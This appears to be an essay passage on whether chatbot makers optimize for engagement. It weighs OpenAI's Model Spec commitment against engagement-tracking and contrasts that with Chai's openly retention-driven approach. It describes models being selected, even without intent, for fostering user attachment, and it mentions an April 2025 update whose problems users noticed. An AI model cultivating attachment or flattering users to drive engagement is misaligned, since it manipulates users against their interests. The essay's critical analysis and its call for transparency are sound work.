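OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section headed "No other objectives". According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, this section commits the company to optimizing responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Excluding only non-beneficial time is reasonable, since people can also spend time on the site usefully, for example by learning algebra, but it leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial.

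The commitment is compatible with OpenAI's August 2025 statement that it watches whether users return. The commitment doesn't specify how much weight the company may give a rise in daily returns when choosing between two versions. A company can select for attachment without intending to, as the example with ten candidates per release showed, so a promise about intentions offers limited protection.

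In the same statement, OpenAI says it holds itself to one test: whether it would feel reassured if someone its staff loved turned to ChatGPT for support. The test works well for a single conversation, but less well for a slight change in manner that looks harmless in every answer and matters only over hundreds of them.

Chai took the opposite position. Irvine and colleagues describe engagement and entertainment as the critical property to optimize in a social chatbot, and retention as the overall measure that commercial companies often aim for. For an app that sells entertainment, this is at least a candid account of the target. This approach treats longer conversations and return visits as evidence of enjoyment because it assumes that people who enjoy a chatbot will talk longer and return more often.

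Outsiders could check whether a company follows its policy of not optimizing for engagement if the company published which signals enter its training rewards, which ones it considers when deciding whether to release a model, and how users of the optimized model compare with a control group. OpenAI has disclosed part of the first two, mainly in its account of the April 2025 update, after users had noticed problems.
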